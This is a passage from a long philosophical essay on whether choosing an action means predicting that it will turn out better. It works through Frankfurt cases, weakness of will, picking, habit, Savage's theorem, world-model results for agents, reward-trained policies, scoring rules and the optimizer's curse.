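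The case changes if the man knows about the lock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom* raises the worry that people can't decide not to do what they believe is impossible. Nobody can decide to jump over their house, and it seems just as impossible to decide not to. If so, a man who knows that he is locked in can't decide to stay. Locke says that a person may prefer what they can do to what they can't, and he counts a paralysed man's sitting still as voluntary if the man prefers it to moving. But he also says that preferring is not quite the same as willing, since a man might prefer flying to walking without ever willing to fly. The man who knows about the lock can therefore think, correctly, that staying is better than leaving, and predict that he will stay, without having chosen to. This counts against the identity reading, because he makes both of the predictions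 that it might identify with a choice without making a choice.

### Jones and Black

The man behind the locked door can still decide to leave, but in Frankfurt's best-known example even the decision is guaranteed. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make him decide to do it and then do it, perhaps with a potion or by manipulating Jones's brain. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt used the case to argue that a person can be morally responsible for an action they could not have avoided.

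The example also reveals a problem with testing whether a forecast influenced an action by asking whether a different forecast would have changed it. The chess player's forecast seemed to play no role because a different one would have led to the same move. Suppose Black wants Jones to sell his house, and Jones sells because he values selling at 8 and keeping the house at 3. If he had valued keeping it at 12, Black would have stepped in and Jones would still have sold. By this test, Jones's forecast played no role either, yet he sold the house *because* he expected to be better off. Frankfurt points out that everything happened just as it would have if Black had not been there. The test should therefore be what actually led to the action. Jones's estimates led him to sell, whereas the chess player need not have estimated anything.

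A common reply to Frankfurt is that Jones still has a slender alternative. Black has to detect some sign that Jones is about to decide the other way, and it is up to Jones whether he gives that sign. In Frankfurt's text, the sign might be a twitch of the face. Uzquiano calls this reply the "flicker of freedom" in *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*. It may help with questions of blame, but it is a poor way to supply a second option, because Jones does not weigh twitching against not twitching, and Frankfurt says that such early phases are not part of the decision.

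Schwarz considers a version in which the intervention actually happens. At the junction, a demon watches your brain and will strike you down if you are about to decide to turn left. The only decision available to you is to turn right. Suppose you have good reason to turn left and know nothing about the demon. If you are rational, you will start to decide on left and be struck down. Decision theory can predict this only if it treats turning left as one of your options, even though you can't choose it. In another variant, the demon makes you decide to turn right whenever you are about to decide to turn left, and vice versa. A rational person then ends up choosing the option with the lower expected value.

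Schwarz is inclined to set such cases aside and apply decision theory only where people have full control over their decisions. This protects the modest claim from the demon by narrowing its scope, but doesn't show that the claim is true in these cases. The restriction may also have to exclude people who merely suspect that there is a demon. Intuitively, the suspicion is a reason not to decide to turn left. But if the demon would prevent that decision, then nobody who makes it gets struck down, so the probability of being struck down given that you decide to turn left is zero, and the danger has no effect on the calculation.

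### Yes or no

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, gives a reason to think that every decision involves an alternative. Deciding whether to go for a walk is answering a question, and the answer can be "yes" or "no". Locke similarly said that once someone has thought of an action in their power, they can't avoid willing one way or the other. Hieronymi even holds that not deciding is itself a decision. This is plausible if a chess player deliberately lets the clock run down, but less plausible if the player falls asleep at the board.

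But Hieronymi adds that a person need not seriously entertain the other answer. Someone who settles whether two times two is four rules out "no" without imagining a world in which "no" is correct. Similarly, a parent can decide to reassure a child without picturing a future in which they do not. This parent does not seem to have predicted that reassuring the child will turn out better than not doing so. A defender could say that the parent believes this without thinking about it, but the existence of a second answer is not evidence that the parent does.

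A question can have two answers even when the person can do only one thing. Jones is deciding whether to sell his house, and "no" is a possible answer to that question, but Black would never let him reach it. So Hieronymi's point shows that a person can decide something without having two available actions to compare, as long as they have a question to settle, but it does not show that refusing is always an option.

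Someone who takes only one future seriously may still have more than one option. Hieronymi describes people who are certain that they will marry their partner or accept a job. They can still reasonably decide to do it, because the outcome depends on their decision, and they are certain of the outcome partly because they are certain of how they will decide. By contrast, it is normally unreasonable to deliberate about whether to die someday, because no decision will prevent death, though some may delay it.

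An outcome can also be uncertain yet beyond anyone's control. Hieronymi's example is a genetic condition with a 30 per cent chance of becoming a terminal illness, whatever the patient does. The patient has two possible futures but can't choose between them, unlike the person who is sure to marry but could choose not to. A forecast can still help the patient make other decisions, such as how much to save or whether to take a long trip this year.

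## Choosing without expecting improvement

On the belief reading, anyone who chooses an action believes it will do better than some baseline. A chess player with one legal move is a doubtful counterexample, because it is unclear whether the player chooses at all. People with several options make better test cases. Some do things they see no good in, or things they think are worse than the alternative. Others pick one of two identical things, or act from habit without asking whether it will help.

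### Seeing some good in an action

The belief reading is related to an older view, which philosophers call the guise of the good, that anyone who acts intentionally sees some good in what they do. Immanuel Kant already described it as an old formula of the schools. The guise of the good is weaker than the belief reading, since a smoker can see some good in a cigarette while believing it would be better not to light it. But someone who saw no good in an action, not even that it would avoid something worse, could hardly expect it to improve anything. A counterexample to the guise of the good would therefore count against the belief reading too.

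One defence starts from the claim that people who act intentionally act for reasons, and that a reason for an action is a fact that gives the action some value. If so, anyone who acts intentionally believes that there is something good about the action. This would also explain why people can usually make sense of what they are doing. Suppose a man carries a bucket of mud into his living room. If he thinks the mud will soothe his bad knee, he and his wife can both understand why he is doing it. If he sees nothing good about it, his behaviour should puzzle him as much as it puzzles her.

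Boswell's *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good* calls this one of the main motivations for the view and answers an objection from Kieran Setiya, who argues that seeing an action as good is not enough to make it intelligible. The man with the bucket might say that it just seemed a good thing to do, and his wife still wouldn't understand why he did it. Boswell replies that the objection works only because nobody has yet spelled out the view's theory of intelligibility in much detail. Even if Boswell is right, people might sometimes do things on purpose that make no sense to them.

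In *The Guise of the Good*, David Velleman (1992) calls the agent in much philosophy of action "a square", who acts intentionally only out of a desire for some outcome and can desire an outcome only by seeing value in it. Velleman doubts that a capacity as general as agency could require such a narrow outlook. For example, a woman in despair might smash her favourite vase because she loves it. She foresees what will happen and wants it to happen, but she doesn't think it will make anything better.

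A defender of the guise of the good can reply that the person with the vase expects to feel relief. She may well expect it, and she might say so herself or put the vase down if a friend offered her another way to let her feelings out. But suppose she says that she felt no relief, had expected none, and would do the same again. If the defender still replies that she must have seen some good in it because she did it on purpose, then no behaviour could count against the view, and "good" would just mean "whatever she was trying to bring about".

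### Acting against one's own judgement

The student who thinks studying is best but goes to the pub is a more familiar case, which philosophers call weakness of will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* defines a person's "better judgment" as their judgement about which option is better overall, whether or not it is wise. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that people ever act against such a judgement, claiming that nobody who believes a better course is open to them will carry on with a worse one.

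In his 1970 essay *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?*, Donald Davidson presented the problem as a conflict between three plausible claims:

1. If people want to do x more than y and believe they are free to do either, they will do x if they intentionally do either.
2. If people judge that it would be better to do x than y, they want to do x more than y.
3. People sometimes intentionally do one thing while believing that they could do another and judging that, all things considered, the other would be better.

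The student judges that studying is better than going to the pub. Claim 2 implies that they want to study more than they want to go to the pub, and claim 1 then implies that they will study if they intentionally do either. But they walk to the pub on purpose, which is the kind of case claim 3 describes.

Davidson's solution distinguishes two kinds of judgement. "All things considered, studying is better" is a conditional judgement about what the student's reasons support taken together. "Going to the pub is better" is an unconditional judgement. The two are logically compatible, much as "the evidence points to rain" is compatible with "it will stay dry". *A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will* explains that the unconditional judgement satisfies claims 1 and 2, while the conditional one satisfies the definition of weakness of will, so all three claims can be true.

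This would save the belief reading, because the student would then believe, unconditionally, that the pub is better. But the only evidence that they judged the pub better is that they went there. If a friend asks, the student says that they ought to be at their desk and doesn't defend the pub, and the next day they wish they had the evening back. If going there on purpose is enough to establish the judgement, the belief reading is true of the student by definition, and we learn nothing from it about what they expected from the evening.

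Another reply is that the student changed their mind. In the original example, the effort of studying subtracted 2, so studying was worth 6 and not studying was worth 4. If by evening the effort seems to subtract 5, studying is worth only 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3, and not studying is now the best option. This reply can be tested, because a student who had changed their mind would defend going to the pub at the time, even if they regretted it later.

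Or perhaps the student couldn't help going to the pub, and so made no choice. But if they would have turned back on hearing that their lecturer was there, they were in control of where they were going.

Both replies must be true of many real evenings. But they don't fit a student who would turn back to avoid the lecturer but doesn't turn back to study, and who says throughout that studying would be better. That student correctly predicts which option has the higher expected value and chooses the other one. A defender could change the baseline and say that the pub is better than staring at a wall, but almost any choice is better than something.

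### Picking

A shopper who takes one of several identical cans of soup does not act against her own judgement. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this "picking" in their 1977 paper *Picking and Choosing*. By their definition, which Sunstein quotes in *Cass Sunstein: Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when differences in their preferences determine which alternative they take, and pick when they are strictly indifferent. Ullmann-Margalit thinks that picking is pervasive, and that commercial societies would be much harder to live in if people tried to choose instead.

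The shopper chose in the ordinary sense, since she had several options and intentionally took one. A defender of the belief reading could deny this by defining "choosing" as taking something because one prefers it, but then the claim that choosers think their option better would simply follow from the definition.

Suppose any can of soup is worth 3 to her and going without is worth 0. Taking the left-hand can is then 3 better than leaving with nothing but no better than taking the right-hand one. Her beliefs explain why she took a can but not why she took the left-hand one.

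Perhaps the shopper had a hidden preference. In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone distinguishes picking from acting on a brute desire, acting on a hunch and tossing a coin. A shopper with a hunch that the left-hand can is fresher has made a prediction, though a poorly supported one. A shopper who simply wants the left-hand can has a preference. The belief reading may be right about the shopper with the hunch, but not every shopper has one. Suppose a penny off either can would make her take that one. Any preference she has must then be worth less than a penny, and the only evidence for it is that she took a can.

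A more convincing reply is that she believed taking either can at once was better than continuing to compare them. That belief does predict an improvement, but the improvement comes from ending the comparison, so the belief supports taking the right-hand can just as strongly. Stone concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification, and that each is desirable in the right circumstances. The shopper can justify buying soup, but she has no preference between the cans to justify.

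Some people choose without judging either option better, or even judging the two equally good. A graduate torn between a job in an orchestra and a job in a hospital may still be torn if the hospital adds £100 to the salary. If the graduate had thought the jobs equally good, the extra money would have settled the matter. The graduate may still accept one of the jobs without believing that it is better than the other, worse, or exactly as good.

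### Habit

A commuter who boards the same train every morning without thinking seems to make no comparison. *Against the guise of the good*, a thesis at the University of Tartu, points out that the guise of the good is a theory of intentional action, as distinct from impulses and automated responses. If boarding the train is an automated response, it is not a counterexample. But treating habits this way would exclude much of what people do each day from the theory. Unlike someone who sneezes, the commuter also knows what she is doing and can say why.

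A defender might say instead that the commuter believes the train is the best way to get to work, although she isn't thinking about it. Jackson took a similar view of people who act spontaneously. This reply can be tested, because it implies that the commuter will take the bus if she learns that the line has closed.

Some habits fail that test. Suppose a man's firm moved on Monday, and on Tuesday he drives to the old office, although he knows the building is empty. His behaviour doesn't reflect his belief. The natural response is that he went there by mistake, not by choice, since he would have turned round as soon as he noticed.

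That seems right, but knowing what someone believes can let us correctly predict how they will react to news even if the belief didn't cause what they did today. The commuter's belief shows in what she would do if something went wrong. On an ordinary morning, though, habit alone may have taken her to the platform, and she would have boarded the same way if she had stopped believing that the train was best but hadn't yet thought about it.

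### What Savage's theorem shows

The as-if reading avoids this problem because it requires only that the commuter's choices fit some assignment of credences and utilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem about when such an assignment exists.

Savage starts with a person's preferences among acts, where an act gives an outcome for every possible state of the world. The person can compare any two acts, and the preferences are transitive. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states make no difference to which act the person prefers. For example, if two picnic plans differ only when it rains, the preference between them depends only on the rainy outcomes. The person also ranks outcomes the same way in every state.

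Savage then extracts probabilities from bets. If someone prefers a bet that pays £10 if it rains to one that pays £10 if a train is late, they treat rain as more probable. Savage assumes that this ranking of events stays the same when the prize changes, and that the person can divide the possible states as finely as necessary, which lets us put a number on each event. For example, suppose someone draws a ball from an urn of 100. If they would rather bet on rain than on drawing a red ball when 30 are red, but would rather bet on red when 31 are, their credence in rain is between 0.30 and 0.31.

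We can then use the probabilities to measure utilities. We set the utility of the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. If someone is indifferent between a walk and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of the best outcome and a 0.3 chance of the worst, the walk has a utility of 0.7 for them. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all his axioms, including some technical ones, prefers one act to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. Only one probability function fits the person's preferences in this way, and only one utility function does once the zero and the unit are fixed.

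The theorem is about the pattern of a person's choices, so it doesn't show that they calculated anything. The commuter may satisfy every axiom without ever having estimated a probability or a utility. Choices alone don't even settle which probabilities to attribute to someone. Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.2 in rain and Ben has a credence of 0.5. Ben cares less than Ann about what happens if it rains and more about what happens if it stays dry: his utilities are 0.4 times hers in the rain and 1.6 times hers in dry weather. If an act gives Ann a utility of r in the rain and d in dry weather, its expected utilities are:

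Ann: 0.2r + 0.8d

Ben: 0.5 × 0.4r + 0.5 × 1.6d = 0.2r + 0.8d

Ann and Ben will always make the same choice, even though they disagree about the weather. Savage gets a unique probability function only by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state, and we can't tell from Ann and Ben's choices whether that assumption is true.

According to Buchak's (2009) review of *Decision Theory and Rationality*, José Luis Bermúdez argues that utility can't explain what causes choices if it merely measures the preferences those choices reveal. On that definition, saying that someone took the train because it had the highest utility would only mean that she took the train because she takes the train.

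The as-if reading can still be useful for prediction. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict a language model's answers to different questions about the same case. The cases concerned patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the villain in the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. They used 500 cases in each domain and asked for 16 responses per case, including probability estimates, decisions and bets. They inferred the number from some responses and used it to predict the others.

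The predictions ranked pairs of responses correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time for highly capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones. Smolin and Wilder point out that a single number could encode any behaviour if there were no restrictions on how to decode it. They therefore required, for example, that a higher degree of belief always make a given decision more likely, or always make it less likely, so it was possible for the test to fail. The results support the view that capable models act as if they had beliefs about the patient or the player, but don't show how the models arrive at their answers, or that they expect their decisions to improve anything.

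### Recovering forecasts from behaviour

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) went further than Savage in one respect. They proved that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, we can work out from its choices how its environment really behaves. They use "world model" to mean a set of approximately correct probabilities for what will happen next if the agent takes a given action in a given state. The term is ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes, and people use it for anything from video generators to learned simulators.

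The researchers assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time. The agent has at least two actions, sees the whole state, and always takes the same action given the same goal and history. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as fetching a key and then opening a door, or a choice between sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. Unlike Savage, they assume nothing about the agent's preferences.

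The procedure for recovering a probability works by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot's attempts to pick up a cup succeed with probability 0.3, and we want to discover this from its policy. We tell the robot that it can do either of two things:

- press a red button, then try to pick up the cup ten times and succeed at most k times
- press a blue button, then try ten times and succeed more than k times

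The robot has to try properly in either case, and can't fail on purpose. If k is 2, it has a 38 per cent chance of achieving the red goal and a 62 per cent chance of achieving the blue one, so an optimal robot presses blue. If k is 3, the chances are 65 and 35 per cent, so it presses red. We start with a low k and raise it until the robot switches from blue to red, looking only at which button it presses first. To get the estimate, we subtract a half from the value of k at the switch and divide by the number of attempts, which gives (3 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.25.

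If p is the true probability, the error is at most:

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21, because each attempt adds two steps and pressing the button adds one. For an optimal robot, the error is at most about 0.14 with ten attempts and about 0.014 with 1,000. Even if the robot is guaranteed only half the best possible chance of success, the bound with 1,000 attempts is about 0.02. So a fairly unreliable agent can still reveal accurate probabilities if it can handle very long goals.

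The result is different for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even an optimal agent of this kind reveal nothing about the size of the probabilities. Suppose a robot must open a door with its next action. It will use the left key whether the left and right keys work 90 and 20 per cent of the time or 3 and 2 per cent of the time. It only has to rank the keys correctly, and if they are equally likely to work, it can use either one without ranking them.

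The researchers also tried to recover probabilities from agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals of depth 10, the average error fell from 0.171 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.066 for agents trained on 10,000. At depth 300, it was 0.031 for the agents with the most experience. The procedure worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, a case the theorem does not cover. But the researchers had built the agents to learn a model of the environment and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, not whether agents built without one acquire it.

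The theorem supports the belief reading only to the extent that it shows the agent's policy contains enough information to work out the probabilities. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it does not show that the agent uses this information to plan, or what the agent "knows" in any deeper sense. If somebody copied the policy into a table of goals, histories and actions, the procedure would recover the same probabilities from the table. The proof does not require an agent to consult a model before it acts, although an earlier title of the paper, *General agents need world models*, could suggest that it does.

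### Replies to the theorem

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and agents that can't see the whole state. The agents must achieve more than half the best possible chance of success, because otherwise they could choose between the two goals by tossing a coin, which would reveal nothing.

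Cifuentes also observes that the agent needs little skill. There is no deadline, so after the first action it can move at random until it reaches the right state. It only has to work out which of the two goals it is more likely to achieve, so its choice of button shows which one it judges more probable. Cifuentes adds that the result might be false if the agent also had to achieve its goals quickly.

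Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent is competent at everything. They prove that a suboptimal policy that always gives the same action for the same goal and current state will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. This is compatible with the original theorem, which also covers agents that remember what has happened and requires competence only up to a given depth. But it is a reason to check an agent's knowledge piece by piece, which Lu and colleagues do with goals that each depend on a single probability. At a depth of 100, their bound on the error is about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the original one. However, checking whether the agent is competent at those goals requires knowing the true probability or having a good estimate of it.

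In one demonstration, a maze had a key and a door in parts where an agent had passed these checks, and a pen and paper in parts where it had not. The agent reached the key and the door by nearly the best route, but it often got stuck going in circles on the way to the pen and paper.

They also prove that when an agent performs badly, we can invent a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would be competent. For instance, if a driver looking for the beach keeps turning left and never finds it, we can draw a map with the beach on the left. That map would explain the driving, but the driver might have the right map and be bad at reading it, which is again the weakness of the as-if reading. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well we can predict what an agent will do in a new environment from its past behaviour,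 even if we assume that a world model guides it.

### Thermostats and policies trained by reward

A thermostat that turns on the heating below 20 degrees is far outside the scope of the theorem. Its designer predicted that heating would warm the room, but the thermostat itself predicts nothing of the kind, even though we can describe it as if it believed that heating would improve the room. If an electrician connected it to an air conditioner by mistake, it would keep the air conditioner running as the room got colder, because its rule depends only on the temperature and not on what happened the last time it switched something on.

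In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that supposedly shows that every good regulator of a system is a model of that system, and some people have thought that even a thermostat must contain a model of the room. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible always does the same thing in the same state. A heater that is permanently on meets that description, and it would be strange to call it a model of anything.

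A policy trained by reward is a harder case because, unlike the thermostat's rule, it changes in response to results. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method, REINFORCE. The program tries an action, receives a reward, and adjusts the policy to make that action more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward. It doesn't have to estimate the value of any action.

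Take a policy that chooses between actions A and B. It stores one number, x, and chooses A with probability q = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). At first x is 0, so q is 0.5. When the program tries A, it adds 0.4 × (1 − q) × the reward to x. When it tries B, it subtracts 0.4 × q × the reward. So if it tries A and receives a reward of 1, x rises to 0.2 and q to about 0.55. If A earns 0.8 on average and B earns 0.4, the average change in x at the first step is:

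0.4 × q(1 − q) × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.04

On average the policy moves towards the better action, and it moves faster when the difference between the two is greater. But it never stores either 0.8 or 0.4. q could reach 0.95 simply because the program has been training for a long time, so that value doesn't mean that A will succeed 95 per cent of the time, or that A is much better than B.

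Developers usually subtract a baseline from the reward to make training more stable. The ideal baseline is close to the policy's average reward, which is the same kind of average as the patient's prior expectation. Some methods train a separate network, called a critic, to predict this average, but others don't use one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one of these, GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. The program samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, so the program makes the two successful answers more likely and the other two less likely. This average summarizes rewards the answers have already received, so it isn't a forecast, and the model doesn't need it to answer questions after training.

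A network might still develop forecasts that nobody designed it to make. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tested this with tasks that require a network to keep track of something it can't observe directly. The researchers used a probe, a small program trained to read information from a network's internal activity. After deliberately weak training by reward, the probe did no better than chance, even on a type of network that could learn the tasks from correct answers. With more training, both the reward and the probe's accuracy rose on one of the tasks. These results show that training by reward doesn't automatically make a network track its situation. But the weakly trained networks also performed about as badly as random play, so the results don't show that a network can succeed without such tracking.

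Choi and colleagues built a probe that predicts how often a large language model will succeed at a given problem, based on the model's internal activity and its uncertainty about each word of an answer. On tasks that included mathematics and programming, the probe was competitive with a critic as large as the model itself, and often more accurate. So a model can carry information about its chance of success even if it has no critic. But that information need not come from reward, because developers had already trained these models on huge amounts of text. The experiment also doesn't show that the models use the information when they answer. The probe estimates the model's average success on a problem, which is the same whichever answer the model gives, so the model could not use that estimate alone to choose an answer.

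## How predictions and choices are judged right or wrong

If every choice contains a prediction, it should be possible to check whether that prediction was right. A forecast of rain tomorrow is wrong if the day stays dry. It is harder to check whether a student was right to study for an exam, because whether they passed or failed, they might have got the same result without studying.

### Scoring a forecast

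People can score a long series of probability forecasts, even though a single dry day does not show that an 80 per cent chance of rain was a mistake. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains that the most obvious scoring rule fails because it rewards exaggeration. That rule gives forecasters a score equal to the probability they assigned to what happened. Someone who believes rain is 80 per cent likely then expects to score 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 by reporting that belief honestly, but 0.8 by claiming to be certain of rain.

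The logarithmic scoring rule uses the natural logarithm of that probability instead. Every score is zero or negative, and scores nearer zero are better. This is how the rule treats the same forecaster:

| Reported chance of rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.59 |
| 0.8 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.50 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.54 |
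| 1 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

The honest report has the best expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if this is true whatever the forecaster believes. The logarithmic rule is one example. Another, described in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), is the older Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between the forecast and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). The logarithmic rule has the further advantage that the total score doesn't depend on how a question is divided up. A forecaster who gives 0.8 to a blue sky, and 0.9 to dry ground if the sky is blue, gets the same total as one who gives 0.72 to both together, because ln 0.8 + ln 0.9 = ln 0.72.

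Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, so the supplement's conclusion that there is roughly one really good way to evaluate a forecaster is a little too strong. Suppose it rains on 90 per cent of days, and one forecaster always says 0.99 while another always says 0.7. The first has the better Brier score (an average penalty of 0.098, compared with 0.13), but the second has the better logarithmic score (−0.44, compared with −0.47). The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic one, so the two sites would rank these forecasters in opposite orders. Both would rank a forecaster who always said 0.9 above either of them.

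A forecast can also fall short of the evidence, whether or not it rains and whether or not the forecaster wants rain. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to forecast events, distinguishes an information gap from a reporting gap. A forecaster has an information gap if they never looked at the satellite pictures, and a reporting gap if they looked but reported a probability that the pictures don't support.

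### The outcome of the option not taken

Choosing an action involves comparing its outcome with those of the alternatives, but the chooser only sees the outcome of the action taken. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) starts from this difficulty, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) divides patients into four groups: those who would survive with or without a treatment, those who would die either way, those it would save and those it would kill. If a patient has the treatment and survives, either it saved them or they would have survived anyway, and nothing that happens later will reveal which. A trial can estimate the survival rates with and without the treatment, but those two rates don't determine the sizes of the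 four groups.

The student's forecasts, 0.8 for passing if they study and 0.4 if they don't, also leave open how the two results are related. The 0.6 chance of wasted effort assumed that studying never turns a pass into a fail. If the two results are independent instead, studying turns a fail into a pass with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the chance that it doesn't help is 0.52. The expected values are 6 and 4 in both cases. Studying therefore has the higher expected value however the two results are related, but whether it will probably turn out to have been wasted effort depends on that relationship.

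Koch and colleagues discuss an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil in which this affects the choice itself. Someone must play Russian roulette with a gun that kills one time in six or a gun that kills one time in seven. A rule gives the first gun one point if the player would survive with it but die with the second, and gives the second gun only half a point in the reverse case. If the two results are independent, the first gun scores 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 on average and the second scores 0.5 × 1/6 × 6/7 = 3/42, so the rule recommends the deadlier gun. Koch and colleagues reply that unequal weights make more sense elsewhere, such as for a judge who cares more about not imposing bail needlessly than about preventing crimes.

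The rule also depends on whether the people who survive one gun would have survived the other, which nobody could observe. If everyone who survives the first gun would have survived the second, the first gun scores 0 and the second scores 0.5 × 1/42 = 1/84. The rule now recommends the safer gun, though the death rates haven't changed.

A forecast about an option can go unscored if that option is rejected. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) considers a decision maker who asks an expert what each action would lead to and then takes one of them. Suppose a hospital will adopt whichever of two treatments the expert rates more likely to succeed, and will pay the expert by the logarithmic rule. The expert's credence in success is 0.5 for treatment A and 0.1 for treatment B. If the expert reports both honestly, the hospital adopts A and the expert's expected score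 is −0.69. If the expert instead reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the hospital adopts B and the expected score is −0.33. The expert can therefore expect a higher payment by lying about A, and the hospital can't detect the lie from the results because nobody tries A.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making several experts compete, so that one expert's gain is another's loss. Even then, forecasts about untaken actions do not enter the score, so experts have no incentive to lie about them or to report them honestly.

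### The optimizer's curse

Selecting an option can introduce an error even when the forecasts have no bias. Suppose that options A and B are both truly worth 0. The chooser's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, and the errors are independent. There are four equally likely cases:

| Estimate of A | Estimate of B | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 |
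| −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose two options are each worth 0, and each is independently estimated at 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.5 on average. Someone who takes the option with the higher estimate and expects to get that value will be disappointed by 0.5 on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

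With one option there is no selection, so the estimate averages 0 and the bias disappears. With n options of this kind, the highest estimate averages 1 − 2¹⁻ⁿ, which is 0.75 for three options and more than 0.99 for ten. In Smith and Winkler's example, which has three options worth 0 and bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 1, the average disappointment is 0.85. According to a textbook passage quoted in the forum essay *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, the average disappointment rises to about 2 with 30 options.

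The disappointment shrinks as the gap between the options' true values grows, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) recalculated it for three options. With a gap of 1, the chooser picks the best option 73 per cent of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average, not 0.22 as in the original paper. With a gap of 3, the chooser picks the best option 98 per cent of the time and the average disappointment is 0.07.

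The curse need not make the choice any worse. In the example with A and B, the chooser loses nothing by picking either, because both are worth 0. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, describes the problem as an overly optimistic estimate of the result, not a bad decision. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) formally separate the gap between the chosen option's estimated and true values from regret, the amount the chooser loses by not taking the option that is truly best. Regret depends only on which option the chooser picks. An adviser who overestimates every option by exactly 100 forecasts badly but still ranks the options correctly, so anyone who picks the one with the highest forecast has no regret.

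Berman and colleagues also found that the best method for one of these tasks, choosing or predicting, can be poor for the other. In their simulated experiments, uncorrected averages were best for picking a treatment. When the treatments were similar, cross-fitting predicted how well the winner would do with less bias. Cross-fitting uses separate parts of the data to pick the winner and to estimate its value. If choosing an option were the same as predicting its value, it would be odd for the two tasks to call for different methods.

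Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what the chooser believed about such options before making the estimate. When both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is:

prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

Here w is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. Suppose options of this kind are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. Option A has an estimate of 6 with a standard error of 1, so w is 9/10 and the corrected estimate is 5.4. Option B has an estimate of 8 with a standard error of 3, so w is 9/18 and the corrected estimate is 4. The correction lowers both estimates and changes the choice from B to A.

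*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) tested this kind of correction on the statistically significant results from 10,000 simulated experiments. With the right prior, the corrected estimates were unbiased even after this selection. But the chooser needs a source for the prior, as readers of the forum essay objected. If such options are worth 7 on average instead of 0, the corrected estimates in the example become 6.1 for A and 7.5 for B, and B is the better choice again.

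One of those readers gave an example in which ignoring the curse does lead to a bad choice. There are ten boxes of gold coins. The first is accurately labeled 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of these labels says 60. Someone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 15 coins fewer than expected and 5 fewer than the first box holds.

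A chooser whose expected values already allow for the uncertainty in each estimate does not expect to be disappointed, so the curse doesn't refute the modest claim that a rational chooser takes an option that no other beats in expected value. The curse also affects people who aren't choosing how to act. For example, a journal that publishes only the most striking forecasts will publish forecasts that are too striking on average.

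### The free choice of goal

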